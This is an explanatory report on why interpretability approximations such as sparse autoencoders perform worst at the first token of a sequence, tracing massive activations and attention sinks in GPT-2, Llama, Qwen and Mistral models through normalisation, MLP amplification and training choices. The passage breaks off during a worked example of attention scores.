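# Why interpretability approximations fail most at the first tokens of a sequence

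## Transformers, token positions and the tools used to interpret them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes, often by replacing the network's internal numbers with simpler approximations. In language models, which split text into a sequence of short units called tokens and predict the next one, these approximations behave strangely at the start of the sequence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the approximations had by far the lowest normalised error at the first position. Yet substituting them into the running model hurt predictions significantly more there than at later positions, except in the earliest layers and the last layer.

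### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a numbered position. This report numbers positions from 0, though several of the papers count from 1. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each vocabulary item coming next.

An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. With h for the vector and F for what a layer computes, one step is

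h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

where Norm is a rescaling explained below. Because layers only add, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

Layers come in two alternating kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then weighs the positions up to and including its own by how well its query matches their keys, and adds up their values in those proportions:

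α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_head) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d_head)

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j W_O

Here d_head is the length of the head's queries and keys, and W_O is a fourth learned matrix. The top line is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The limit m ≤ i is the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. Without it, the model could copy the next token in training instead of predicting it.

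At position 0 the sum in the softmax denominator has a single term, identical to the numerator, so α_00 = 1 whatever the query and key are. Every head therefore returns that position's own value vector. No other token contributes to the result, and in that sense Lee (2025) is right, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, that attention never updates the first token. But attention still changes the vector, because the heads of a layer together apply one linear map there, the same for every prompt (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). Position 0 is also the only position that all the others can attend to.

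The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

Both kinds of layer take in a normalised copy of the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training:

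LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

The numbers μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of x, g and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The Llama models use RMSNorm, a cheaper version from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, who dropped the subtraction of the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / r(x), with r(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

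When the coordinates of x average to zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output, apart from the b that LayerNorm adds. Both discard the vector's length. Multiplying x by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, except for the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A vector can therefore be enormous in the residual stream while every layer receives an input of ordinary size.

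### Approximations and the scores that go with them

An interpretability approximation replaces an activation x with a simpler vector x̂, or a nonlinear step with a linear one. Researchers often linearise normalisation. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their analysis of small models because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. That qualification is important to their argument because the scaling factor 1/r(x) differs from token to token, most of all at tokens with very long vectors.

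The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known tool of the replacing kind. It holds a learned dictionary of directions, called features, many more than the activation has coordinates, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the version that Gao and colleagues favour, an encoder scores every feature, the TopK function keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder adds up the chosen directions:

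z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The layer-by-layer comparison in GPT-2 small used 32,768 features with 32 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A transcoder has the same sparse form, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that researchers can follow features through a step that is otherwise hard to interpret.

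Probes and steering vectors both assume that a single direction can represent a property, and neither reconstructs the activation. A probe is a simple classifier, usually of the form σ(w · x + b), where σ converts the result to a probability. Researchers train it to detect a property from an activation, such as whether the text is in French. Probes can also help evaluate an SAE. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on one feature at a time and kept the best score. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations during a run, often at many positions at once, to push the model towards a certain tone or behaviour.

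How good is a reconstruction? The plainest answer is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². To compare models and layers, researchers usually divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Long vectors strongly affect this ratio. If one vector out of 64 lies ten times as far from the mean as each of the other 63, it accounts for 100/163 of the variance, or 61 per cent. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to length one before they compute any error, whereas Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compute FVU on activations at their original scale. A small error at the first position can therefore mean rather different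 things in the two kinds of study.

Delisle and Tan deal with the dominance of long vectors in another way. They find the first principal component, PC1, which is the single direction along which the activations vary most, remove it from both the activations and the error, and recompute the ratio. They call the result content FVU. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the ordinary score splits exactly:

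FVU = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

With w₁ at 0.99 and PC1 rebuilt perfectly, an excellent-looking FVU of 0.002 corresponds to a content FVU of 0.2.

In splicing, the researcher runs the model with x̂ in place of x and measures how the predictions change. One measure is the rise in cross-entropy, the average of −log p(correct next token). Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over the vocabulary, where p is the original prediction and q is the spliced one. KL divergence reflects any change in the prediction, while cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next and can even fall by chance.

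These numbers also depend on the baseline. Some studies report the share of loss that a reconstruction recovers compared with setting the activation to zero. This is a very low bar, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 per cent on this measure in GPT-4. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing budget.

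When splicing, it is easy to confuse the position where the replacement happens with the position where the prediction gets worse. These can differ because attention carries errors to later positions, so an error at position 0 can affect every prediction in the sequence, while an error at the last position can affect only one.

### Error in an activation and damage to the output

Squared error counts a miss in every direction alike. Damage depends on what the rest of the model does with the vector, and normalisation supplies a case simple enough to work out by hand. Write x̂ = x + δ, and split δ into a part along x and a part δ⊥ at right angles to it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, show that for small δ, and leaving aside the learned scale g,

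Norm(x + δ) − Norm(x) ≈ δ⊥ / r(x)

The part along x vanishes, since it only makes the vector longer or shorter. The rest shrinks in proportion to the size of x. Peng and colleagues derived this to explain why updates during training barely turn a long vector, but the algebra is the same for a reconstruction error. An error of length 10 has a squared error of 100 whatever its direction. If it points along x, it doesn't change what the next layer receives. If it is at right angles to x, it turns x by about 6 degrees when x has length 100 and by 45 degrees when x has length 10.

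Normalisation alone does not explain why the first position fares worse in GPT-2. Two errors that are equally large relative to their vectors, and at the same angle to them, turn those vectors equally far.

Measurements show the same gap between the two quantities. When Gao and colleagues fixed the layer and the number of active features and varied only the dictionary size, squared error and the rise in cross-entropy followed a clean power law, which is presumably why so many people use one as a proxy for the other. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, they found no clear relation. In the last two layers, the error fell while the rise in cross-entropy kept growing. A lower error is therefore decent evidence that one SAE is better than a similar SAE at the same site, but weak evidence about anything else.

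### First position, BOS token, attention sink, massive activation

Papers on this subject often use "first position", "BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token", "attention sink" and "massive activation" interchangeably, because in many models all four apply to the same token. The first position is a place in the sequence, and the BOS token is a vocabulary item that some models put there. Peng and colleagues note that Llama and Mistral models do so, while Qwen and Pythia models start directly with the text. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of a token's residual stream.

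In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token of each sequence to separate the effect of position from that of the token. They measured the share of heads in which a position received, on average, more than 30 per cent of the attention from itself and the positions after it. In Llama-2-7B, the first position still exceeded this threshold in 92 per cent of heads, although it now held an ordinary token, and the displaced BOS token exceeded it in 76 per cent. This suggests that both the position and the token can create a sink. In Mistral-7B the token had the larger effect, with 17 per cent of heads exceeding the threshold at the first position and 64 per cent at the displaced BOS token.

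Deleting the BOS token gives a similar split. Peng and colleagues found that this reduced the share of heads with a sink at position 0 from 94 to 89 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, with nearly all of the loss in the first two layers, and from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B. Training history also seems to matter. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that a model trained with BOS always at the start lost its sink when they removed the token, while a model trained without BOS still formed a slightly weaker sink at the first token. The first result fits Mistral but is hard to reconcile with Llama, so a finding "at BOS" in one model family does not reliably carry over to another.

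*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations in this model occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the starting token, while in Mistral-7B they also occur at punctuation and at some words with little meaning of their own. A token with massive activations is a high-norm token, because its residual-stream vector is many times longer than the median. Excluding position 0 from an analysis therefore removes all such tokens in some models but misses several in others.

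An outlier dimension, unlike a massive activation, is a coordinate with large values across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none were coordinates where massive activations occurred.

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The four models below predict text about equally well.

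| Training variant | Share of heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Layer outputs normalised too; inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The DynamicTanh model still used its first token as an attention sink but did not produce the extreme values. An approximation that fails only because of those values should work in that model, while one that fails because so many heads attend to the first token should fail as badly there as in other models.

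## How the first token acquires extreme activations

When a transformer starts processing a text, the first token's vector has about the same norm as any other token's. A few layers later, some of its coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than before. They stay that large through the middle of the network and shrink shortly before the output.

Sun, Chen and colleagues were the first to describe this pattern systematically. They ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through several models and recorded the largest values after each layer. In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations first appeared in the output of the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared in the fourth layer. The largest values they reported were 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

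These massive activations hardly depended on the text. Across the 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared, LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average cross-entropy) rose from 4.88 to 5,729. It stayed at 4.88 when they used the activations' average values instead, and zeroing the same number of median-sized activations also did no harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, constants that a model relies on but does not compute from the text. They suggested that the first token is a natural place to keep such constants because every later token can attend to it. They left open how the weights produce the values.

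### Attention at position 0 is a fixed map

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. Write h_0 for the residual-stream vector at position 0 and h̃_0 for its normalised copy. With the fixed linear map at position 0 written as W_VO, each attention layer makes the update

h_0 ← h_0 + h̃_0 W_VO, with W_VO = Σ_heads W_V W_O

In the early layers, this map moves the first token's vector towards a particular direction s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call s the trigger direction because it causes an early MLP to produce enormous outputs.

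Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. In a test that placed every vocabulary item at position 0 in turn, 31,887 of 32,000 items developed them in Llama 2 7B, and 127,956 of 128,256 did in Llama 3 8B. The lowest share among the seven models was 98.4 per cent, in the two Qwen2.5 models. The same items rarely produced massive activations at later positions. Most of the exceptions at position 0 were rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings were still close to their random starting values. This fits the explanation fairly well, since training can only have fitted W_VO to embeddings that it had adjusted.

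Mistral-7B is an exception. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that its first token developed massive activations when it was a BOS token, but not when it was an ordinary token. Sun, Chen and colleagues had listed the starting token among the places where Mistral-7B has massive activations, so their observation holds only when the sequence starts with a BOS token.

The fixed map also implies that if a prompt consists of one token repeated many times, with no BOS token in front, every token in it should become a high-norm token. Llama models encode position only in the queries and keys, so the values contain no information about position. Every position in such a prompt therefore averages identical values, and since attention weights sum to one, it gets exactly the result that position 0 gets. The vectors are still identical in the next layer, and the same reasoning applies to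 every layer after it. In these models, the process starts when the attention output contains nothing from any different token, and in normal text only the first position reliably meets this condition.

### An early MLP amplifies the trigger direction

The MLPs in Llama and Qwen models multiply two linear readings of their input. For output coordinate k,

MLP(h̃)_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(a_i · h̃) · (u_i · h̃)

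The sum runs over the MLP's hidden units. Unit i applies the gate weight vector a_i and the up weight vector u_i to its input, and contributes to coordinate k with weight D_ki. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the gate readings of high-norm tokens almost unchanged at the layer where the extreme values arise. Dropping it turns the output into a quadratic function of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction dominates that function:

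MLP(h̃)_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (a_i · h̃)(u_i · h̃) ≈ λ_k (s · h̃)² = λ_k · d · cos²(s, h̃)

Here λ_k is a very large eigenvalue and s is its eigenvector. The last step holds because a normalised vector has length √d. Squaring the cosine makes the layer highly selective. An input whose cosine with s is 0.5 produces an output 100 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05.

The large eigenvalues come from certain hidden units with unusually large output weights D_ki. In these units, a_i and u_i point in nearly the same direction, so multiplying the input's dot products with the two gives something close to a square. The massive coordinates also share almost the same s, so they rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios to each other, whatever the token.

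Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, questioned this derivation's assumption that SiLU changes nothing. They compared the gate readings before and after SiLU at the first token of six models. Only LLaMA-2-7B came reasonably close to meeting the assumption, with a cosine of 0.97 between the two readings. The cosine was 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B.

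Their own derivation does without it. They looked at a single coordinate c of the MLP's input and let its value x grow. For large positive x, SiLU passes the units with a positive gate weight on c and shuts off those with a negative one, which leaves

MLP(h̃)_k ≈ x² Σ_{i: a_ic > 0} D_ki a_ic u_ic

The correction changes which hidden units matter, but the growth is still quadratic. In these models, the trigger direction lies close to a single coordinate, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one prompt of five random tokens, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. One hidden unit out of 8,192 accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the squared weight in the sum.

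To test whether coordinate 894 was responsible, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors with a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not. In a second experiment, they overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. It stayed near 89 per cent for every value down to −2.5 and fell to about 46 per cent only below −7.5. The attention sink therefore doesn't need the large positive value that the first token normally has, since it remained intact even at 0, an ordinary value for other tokens, though a strongly negative value can weaken it.

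Very few weights are involved in producing the first token's extreme activations. Oh and colleagues fed a BOS token to Llama-3-8B and picked out the five hidden units with the largest values in its second layer. The gate and up weights of these units make up about 0.0005 per cent of the model's parameters. Setting them to zero raised average perplexity over three datasets from 8.2 to 122.7 and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 73.0 to 39.4 per cent. Keeping those weights and zeroing all the others in the same two matrices left accuracy at 71.0 per cent. In Llama-3-70B, this second experiment lowered accuracy more, from 80.1 to 59.4 per cent, so larger models seem to make more use of the other units in that layer.

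Oh and colleagues also found that the extreme values begin in the MLP's hidden units, before the output weights write them to the residual stream. This corrected the 2024 description by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who had looked only at the residual stream between layers.

### The residual stream carries the values until late layers cancel them

Because the residual stream is a running sum, later layers don't need to renew the large values after the amplifying layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers' contributions to the massive coordinates were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the activations themselves. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in an eight-layer MLP with no residual connections, trained on images of handwritten digits, large values appeared in the first layer and then faded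 from layer to layer. Such a small network is very different from a language model, but the result is what one would expect if the residual stream carries the large values.

Near the output, one or a few layers write values of similar size and opposite sign to the same coordinates. The amplifiers in these late layers have the same quadratic form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and MLP blocks separately, so their results below are converted to ordinary layers, counting from 1.

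| Model | Layers | Values introduced by | Values cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45 to 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

If the model did not cancel the massive activations before the final normalisation, it would predict nearly the same second token whatever the first one was. Normalising a vector with massive activations makes all its other coordinates tiny, and the normalised vectors of different first tokens become almost identical. In Llama 2 7B, their cosine similarity approaches 1 after the amplifying layer.

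The length of the plateau seems to depend on how often the model uses ordinary attention. *Hybrid* models replace many of their ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute because it doesn't compare every pair of tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the first token's activations in models with different proportions of the two. With few ordinary attention layers, isolated spikes appeared just before each one. As the proportion rose, the spikes joined up and approached the steady plateau of a standard transformer. This suggests that the ordinary attention layers use these extreme values.

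### Full stops and line breaks can take the same route

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the fixed map sometimes also applies to a full stop in the middle of a text, even though that token can attend to everything before it. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as g, the learned scale in RMSNorm. Multiplying by g therefore makes their normalised vectors unusually long in the early layers, and many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. Because nearly all the attention weight is on its own value, the token undergoes almost the same linear map as a first token. This moves its vector towards the trigger direction, and the same MLP amplifies it.

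This explains why punctuation can develop massive activations, but not why only some of it does. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the heads favour the token itself regardless of the preceding context. If so, every full stop should develop massive activations, yet in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or line break does. The hybrid models follow the same pattern. In the example text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the large values appeared at "Summer" and at the first full stop.

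When Oh and colleagues ran Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the massive activations appeared at the first full stop. With a BOS token at the start, they appeared there and not at the full stop. When the BOS token was inserted after the full stop, both tokens had them. An early token with massive activations can evidently prevent a later one from acquiring them, at least in this model, but these experiments don't show how.

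### GPT-2 marks the first position directly

GPT-2 arrives at a similar result by a different route. It adds a learned position vector p_i to each token's embedding, so the first position carries its own mark before any attention takes place. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, took the position vector for position 0, passed it alone through the MLP of the first layer and added the two together:

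e_0 = p_0 + MLP_1(p_0)

Most of the 768 coordinates of e_0 are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. A test of whether e_0 describes what happens with real text compared the same MLP's outputs on token embeddings with and without the position vector. At position 0, the difference between the outputs had a cosine above 0.99 with e_0. When the first layer's normalisation and attention were included, the median cosine fell to 0.76, so the approximation is good but not exact.

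The outliers thus begin in the first layer. Coordinate 447 grows most in the MLP of the third layer and reaches about 3,000. Earlier work that Sun, Chen and colleagues cite found values of up to 3,000 in the penultimate layer of GPT-2, so if the model cancels them, it does so at the very end. Gao and colleagues found SAE reconstructions especially damaging at the first position in roughly these layers.

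Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one component at a time and measured what share of the attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text went to position 0, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero | 56.1% |
| Position vector 0 replaced by position vector 1 | 1.7% |
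| Directions e_0 and e_1 swapped in the output of the first MLP | 3.5% |
| Directions p_0 and p_1 swapped in the same output | 55.7% |
| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 36.7% |

Nearly all of the difference came from the first token's position vector, and almost none from its identity. Swapping the raw position vectors after the MLP had no noticeable effect, because later layers rely on the MLP's transformed version of them. In most of these layers, the heads' constant query bias matches the three outlier coordinates, so tokens throughout the text attend to position 0. Removing those coordinates from the keys still left almost two thirds of that attention in place. The largest values in the vector are therefore only part of what distinguishes the first position, even in the model whose circuit researchers have traced most closely.

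None of these parts is found in every model. Llama models have no learned position vectors, and many models with attention sinks have no query bias. Findings about coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small therefore don't transfer well to the weights of a Llama model, although the outcome looks much the same.

### One layer or several

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) argues that massive activations always begin in one layer, called the massive emergence layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. In earlier layers, RMSNorm enlarges all tokens by similar amounts. In layer 7, the first token's vector becomes concentrated in coordinates where RMSNorm's learned scale g is large, so its normalised copy is much longer than those of other tokens. The MLP then amplifies it further. Shi and colleagues examined the two components separately and found that the MLP generates the massive activations,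 while RMSNorm mainly regulates their size.

This seems to give normalisation a larger role than in the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because the earlier analysis merges g into the weights that follow it, and so counts anything g contributes as part of the MLP. Both groups find that the extreme activations appear suddenly in an early layer and then keep nearly the same direction across inputs and layers. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so the nearly constant direction in that model can't come from a fixed embedding at the start.

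In many models, a single layer introduces the extreme activations, but this isn't true of all models. In Qwen2.5 7B, two successive MLPs introduce them. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* by deleting what particular MLPs add to the BOS token. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, deleting one contribution only partly reduced the effects of the massive activations. To remove the effects, they had to delete all the contributions, which came from three layers in Pythia and two in Qwen2.

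In LLaMA3 8B, deleting only the first MLP's contribution kept the BOS token's vector within twice the length of the others, instead of letting it grow to more than 100 times their length. However, Oh and colleagues found that the weights that produce the large values are in this model's second layer. Both results can be right if the first MLP helps turn the vector towards the trigger direction and the second MLP amplifies it. So removing the massive activations by intervening in a layer does not show that the layer produces them.

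The quadratic amplifier makes activations grow fast and large, but it is not the underlying cause. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of MLP. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard gated MLP and 3,369 with the simpler kind that GPT-2 uses. When they replaced the MLPs with single linear layers or with more attention layers, the largest values were only 688 and 637 respectively, and they built up gradually over many layers.

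### What training decides

Which coordinates become massive depends largely on the random seed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed. The three coordinates with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run that the paper followed closely, the final top three had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The position of the token with the largest activations also varied between runs and was not always 0, so an analysis that assumes position 0 can miss that token.

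The size of the activations depends heavily on weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak of a massive activation scales roughly with λ^(−1/2), where λ is the strength of the decay, so halving λ makes the peak about 40 per cent higher. Without decay, they saw no peak within the period they observed. The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues show the same tendency. Without weight decay, their largest activation was 12,275 instead of 3,818, while the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46 to 34 per cent and perplexity became slightly worse. Beyond a certain point, a larger activation does not help the model, because normalisation has already made the vector almost constant and the extra size barely changes it.

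One explanation for the growth is that it reduces the training signal, or gradient, that reaches position 0. Every later token that attends to position 0 sends a gradient back to it, and these gradients add up. Normalisation divides the gradient by r(x), as Peng and colleagues derive, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient rose as the vector became shorter, and the product of gradient and length stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the single largest coordinate had no special effect. The gradient therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, although descriptions of massive activations usually focus on one or two coordinates.

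Sun, Chen and colleagues called massive activations indispensable, and their experiments leave little doubt that this is true of a model that has already been trained. But a new model can be trained to work without them, and some of the evidence comes from the same paper. They trained a GPT-2 whose attention heads had an extra learned key and value, independent of the text. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

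Letting the model regulate its attention output directly also reduces extreme activations. In *gated attention*, the model multiplies the output of its attention heads by factors it computes from the current token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a separate gate for each head reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 186 at the same perplexity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar drop in Pythia-410M, from 17,536 at the first token to 378.

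Some changes of architecture fail to prevent the outlier. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that make their predictions only from a protected part of the residual stream, which was meant to stay free of outliers. The outlier still formed there during training, at the start token and in a fixed coordinate. It was smaller than usual but more concentrated on that token. The protected stream may have failed because, unlike the successful changes, it gave the attention heads no other way to do what they use the first token for.

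### One long vector dominates the whole matrix

A single high-norm token affects any statistic that covers the whole sequence, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound on this effect. The rows of the matrix X are the residual-stream vectors of a sequence, M is the squared length of the first row, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. A unit direction v captures a squared length of ‖Xv‖², and the maximum over all v is σ_1², the square of X's largest singular value.

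Now choose v to point along the first token's vector. This direction captures all of M, together with whatever part of the other vectors happens to lie along it. Call that part αR, with α between 0 and 1. The best direction must do at least as well, so

σ_1² / (M + R) ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R) ≥ M / (M + R)

Suppose the first vector in a sequence of 64 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is then 10,000 times that of any other vector, while the other 63 squared lengths add up to 63 in the same units. The first vector's direction therefore holds at least about 99.4 per cent of the total squared length.

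Researchers often summarise how evenly a matrix uses its singular directions by the entropy −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the j-th direction's share of the total squared length. The entropy is 0 if one direction holds all the squared length. Using natural logarithms, the theorem implies that the entropy in the example above is at most 0.064, compared with 4.16 if the matrix used all 64 directions equally.

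Measurements closely match the theory. In Pythia 410M, the bounds were nearly exact in the middle layers, where σ_1² was almost equal to the squared length of the BOS token's vector. Across six models, jumps in that vector's length between layers had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In LLaMA3 8B, deleting the first MLP's contribution kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and removed the attention sinks. A similar intervention in Pythia 410M restored the entropy but left the sinks in place, so the dominant direction and the sinks do not always depend on each other.

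Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a phase in which the model compresses its representations, but the theorem supports a more modest reading. The bound M / (M + R) depends on the other tokens only through their total squared length. The entropy would fall even if their vectors stayed as varied as they were before the first token grew, because they now make up a tiny share of the total squared length. Testing whether a model compresses the content of a text requires removing the high-norm tokens from the matrix and recomputing the entropy.

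The effect persists with more text because, after the amplifying layer, the first tokens of different sequences have activation vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and each new sequence adds another long vector along it. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean activation, but this changes little when only one token in 64 or one in 1,000 has a long vector. The first principal component (PC1) of a large set of activations is therefore essentially the first token's direction. Its share of the variance depends mainly on the length of the first token's vector and the number of ordinary tokens that accompany it.

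## How later tokens use the first token

Position 0 can influence later positions only through attention, and in large models it receives most of their attention. Barbero and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for this pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced its cause to the softmax.

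Suppose a head copies information from apostrophes. When the text contains no apostrophe, the head has nothing to copy, but its softmax weights must still add up to one. Weight on ordinary tokens would add irrelevant content to the residual stream, so the head does the least harm by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues argue that position 0 suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

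### From a long vector to a constant key

Attention layers receive the normalised copy of the first token's vector, in which no coordinate can exceed √d. In Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, an activation of 2,600 therefore enters the next layer as at most 64, before the learned scale. If C is the set of massive coordinates, which dominate this copy in nearly fixed ratios, the first token's key in any head is roughly

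k_0 = h̃_0 W_K ≈ Σ_{c in C} h̃_0c · (row c of W_K)

The first token's key is therefore a nearly fixed mixture of a few rows of W_K. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys typically span only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. To create a sink, training only has to turn the queries towards the first token's key. In a typical head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens were closer to the first token's key than to ordinary keys, while in a head without a sink they were about equally far from both. This comparison covers only two heads and uses a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

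Direct measurements in LLaMA3-8B support the same explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) splits each attention score into the lengths of the query and key and the cosine of the angle between them. Although the first token has the longest vector in the residual stream, its keys were much shorter than those of other tokens. Short keys on their own would lower its scores, but their cosine with the queries was so large that the scores were still the highest. Its value vectors were also unusually short.

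Gu and colleagues also tested prompts that repeat a single token. In a Llama model, every token in such a prompt should have a high norm. The share of heads with a sink at position 0 fell from more than 90 per cent to zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, because no position stood out any more. In GPT2-XL, whose learned position vectors still mark the first position, the share was 62 per cent.

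### One head in numbers

Consider the last token in a sequence of 64, and a head with d_head = 64. The query has length 16. The first token's key has length 8 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query. The other 63 keys are twice as long, but their cosine with the query is only 1/16. The scores are

first token: 16 × 8 × 0.5 / √64 = 8

each other token: 16 × 16 × (1/16) / √64 = 2

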